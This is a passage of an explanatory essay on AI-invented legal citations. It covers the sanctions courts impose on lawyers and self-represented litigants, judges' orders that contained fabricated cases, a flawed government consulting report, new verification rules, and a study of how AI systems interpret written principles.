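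Courts are generally lenient with people who represent themselves. The Charlotin database has 50 entries dated 13 to 26 January 2026, and 30 of them concern such litigants. It records a warning in 15 of the 30 and an order to pay money in only two. In one Florida case, the court recommended against sanctions because the plaintiff had no lawyer, had tried to correct the errors and had dropped the claims voluntarily. This leniency seems fair to someone who did not know that AI invents cases, but it means sanctions can do little to prevent the next filing. Larger fines would not help much, because a penalty can deter only people who know they are taking a risk.

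### What a penalty costs and who pays it

The case for sanctions is stronger for lawyers, and penalties have risen. In April 2025 a judge in New York put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. By December, Bloomberg Government had reported a $15,500 fine in Oregon and an order in Illinois for a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered the false citations. Demir cites *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a March 2026 decision by the Sixth Circuit appeals court, as an example of the trend towards fees, fines and referrals to the bar for unverified citations.

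Most lawyers who are caught pay far less than the $110,204 in *Couvrette*, the largest sum Vaquill AI found in the 587 American entries involving lawyers. It found a sum of money in 158 of those entries, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. The sums combine fines with orders to pay an opponent's fees.

The *Flycatcher* brief shows how such amounts compare with the cost of doing the work. If its author had spent ten minutes on each of his 60 cases, he would have needed ten hours. At $575 an hour, the rate Failla accepted for the opposing lawyer, that is $5,750. A lawyer who cared only about money would check if

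*p* × penalty > cost of checking,

where *p* is the chance that an unchecked brief leads to a penalty. With a penalty of $3,000, he would not check even if he were certain to be caught. With a penalty of $110,204, he would check once *p* rose above about 5 percent.

The calculation leaves out the damage to lawyers' reputations and the risk to their licences, which probably deter them most. Clients also commonly pay for the hours spent checking. Still, the calculation suggests that raising the chance of detection may deter lawyers more than raising the typical fine.

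Fee awards help with detection. In October 2026 Failla ordered the *Flycatcher* lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had uncovered and reported his false citations. She reasoned that courts depend on lawyers to report an opponent's faulty citations. National Law Review suggests that the award may give lawyers a financial reason to police each other's filings. She also cut the fees by 10 percent, largely because the sanctioned lawyer worked alone and had limited means, so the amount an opponent can recover depends partly on who made the mistake.

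This system fails if neither side has checked the citations. In the Mississippi case, both sides had filed AI-assisted briefs that cited non-existent cases. Judge Aycock fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 and barred two of them from her court for two years. If she had trusted each side to catch the other's errors, she could have based her ruling on invented law from both.

Judges also use penalties to encourage lawyers to be honest about false citations they have filed. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming, according to Vaquill AI. The Ninth Circuit made a similar remark in June 2026 when it suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. The prospect of a lighter penalty gives a lawyer who discovers a false citation a reason to report it quickly, before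 the other side spends money answering it.

Sanctions are also uneven, partly by design. Judge Margo Brodie held in October 2026 that the lawyer in *Mercante v. Tarzia* had broken Rule 11 by citing an invented case, but she imposed no sanction. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) explains that Rule 11 sanctions are discretionary and must go no further than needed to deter repetition. Another judge had already warned the lawyer that future errors would bring a penalty. A warning may well be enough to deter one careless lawyer, but other lawyers who read about the case learn that a first offence can go unpunished.

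The harshest penalties may also fall on the wrong person. The company that lost by default in *Flycatcher* had hired a lawyer so that it would not have to check the law itself.

### Rulings and reports that no opponent sees in draft

In a lawsuit, the other side can usually challenge a false citation before the judge relies on it. But if the false citation is in the judge's own order, nobody outside the judge's chambers can challenge it before the order is issued, and the order can take effect at once.

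On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports that his order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and two defendants nobody had sued. The order cited an appeals court decision that does not exist and relied on declarations by people who appear nowhere in the case. Grassley (2025), as chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote that the order also misquoted the statute.

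That last error is especially serious for an interpreter. The dispute was about what the state had forbidden schools to teach, and the order attributed to the law passages that the legislature never wrote. A reader could apply every canon of construction correctly to those passages and learn nothing about the real statute.

The state's lawyers noticed the errors, and Wingate replaced the order but declined to explain what had happened. In October 2025 he told Grassley that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant", according to MyJoyOnline. He maintained that the mistakes were clerical and had not affected his legal reasoning. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit disagreed a year later, vacating the injunction he had issued after the faulty order. It sent the case to another judge because an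 observer might question whether the proceedings had been impartial. The appeals court called the first order a "botch job", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

The errors came to light because one side had a strong interest in attacking the order and lawyers able to do it. Errors in a New Jersey ruling came to light the same way. Judge Julien Neals withdrew that ruling, in a shareholder lawsuit, in July 2025 after a lawyer pointed out false quotations in it. Neals later said that an intern had used ChatGPT. In both courts, a junior member of staff used an AI tool, and the judge issued the text without the checks that courts require of lawyers.

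A lawyer's false citation can also pass unchecked into a ruling. American judges often ask the winning side to draft an order, which they then sign. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the husband's lawyer apparently drafted an order that relied on two non-existent cases, and the trial judge signed it. The wife appealed, and in June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The order would have stood if she had been unable to afford an appeal.

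Reports for governments can get even less scrutiny, because there may be no opposing party. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department about the automated system that penalises people on welfare. The report attributed an invented quotation to a federal court judgment and cited academic works that do not exist. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after the department had published the report. Deloitte then issued a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used a language model, and agreed to refund part of its fee. The refund worked somewhat like a sanction, but it depended on a reader who happened to know the field and checked the report.

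AI systems that interpret their own written rules ordinarily have no such reader. Developers increasingly train models to follow principles written in plain language, and a model must then decide how a principle applies to a user's request. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares this with what courts do. A vague statute also allows several readings, but canons of construction limit judges' choices, and higher courts review the results in public. The usual methods for training AI systems include no equivalent review.

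He, Nadeem and colleagues tested two substitutes on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations with chatbots. One rewrites rules that interpreters apply differently, much as a legislature might amend an unclear law. The other instructs interpreters in how to read the rules, as canons of interpretation do for judges. Both made a panel of interpreters more consistent. Consistency is a limited goal, since interpreters can all agree on a poor reading. The experiment also did not involve searching for outside evidence. Still, it suggests a way to improve interpretation when nobody is present to object and there is no obvious party to fine.

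### New rules on verification

Courts and regulators have responded mostly by imposing explicit duties to verify. The table gives the position in autumn 2026, drawing on Demir, UNC Law Library and Macintosh Zheng.

| Place | What the rule requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Filings must verify that the authorities in them exist and are accurately cited | The state supreme court amended its rules in late May 2026 |
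| Texas | Whoever signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | The state supreme court gave preliminary approval on 26 June 2026 |
| California (lawyers) | Lawyers must verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate | The State Bar has proposed it; public comment closed on 6 August 2026 |
| California (courts) | Courts must adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output | In force since 1 September 2025 |
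| Ontario | Parties must certify in their written arguments that every cited case is authentic | In force |

The two California measures apply to different people. The State Bar's proposal would change lawyers' rules of professional conduct, so it would not bind someone without a lawyer. The rule for courts is the only measure in the table aimed at mistakes like Wingate's.

The others may not add much. *Park v. Kim* held that Rule 11 already requires lawyers to read what they cite, and the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule of its own but did not adopt it. A lawyer who ignores the existing duty can sign a new form just as carelessly, as Lindsay's sworn account of her checking shows. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they understand the risks of AI and then file a tainted brief anyway. She still thinks that certificates and compulsory training might reduce the number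 of such briefs over time, because some lawyers have plainly never heard the warnings.

Macintosh Zheng argues that self-represented people will sign Ontario's certificate in good faith because they believe the cases they cite exist. Canada's Federal Court requires parties to disclose their use of AI, but a judge cannot tell from the disclosure whether a citation is real. A form could help self-represented people more if it included a warning that AI systems invent cases and listed somewhere to look up a case for free.

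A duty to check AI output also depends on readers being able to recognise its mistakes. TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı* reports a warning from Lord Sales, a senior British judge, that the greater long-term danger is people gradually losing this ability. If junior lawyers and clerks learn the law mainly from AI summaries, fewer of them will have it. Nobody has yet measured such a decline among lawyers.

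Some judges have tried requiring evidence of checking rather than just a promise. In January 2026 a federal court in Montana told a self-represented litigant to file a paper copy of the source for every authority he cited. He had to find each case to comply, so the order would have worked even if he had never heard that AI invents cases. The copies would have to come from a court or an established database, because when the judge in *Mata* asked for the missing opinions, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had written.

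An order like that also takes time and printing to follow, and it would not reveal a one-sided search. The woman with the e-bike could attach authentic copies of four decisions in her favour and never learn of the binding one against her. The city's lawyer might cite it, but the duty to disclose adverse authority would not require this, because the ruling helps the city.
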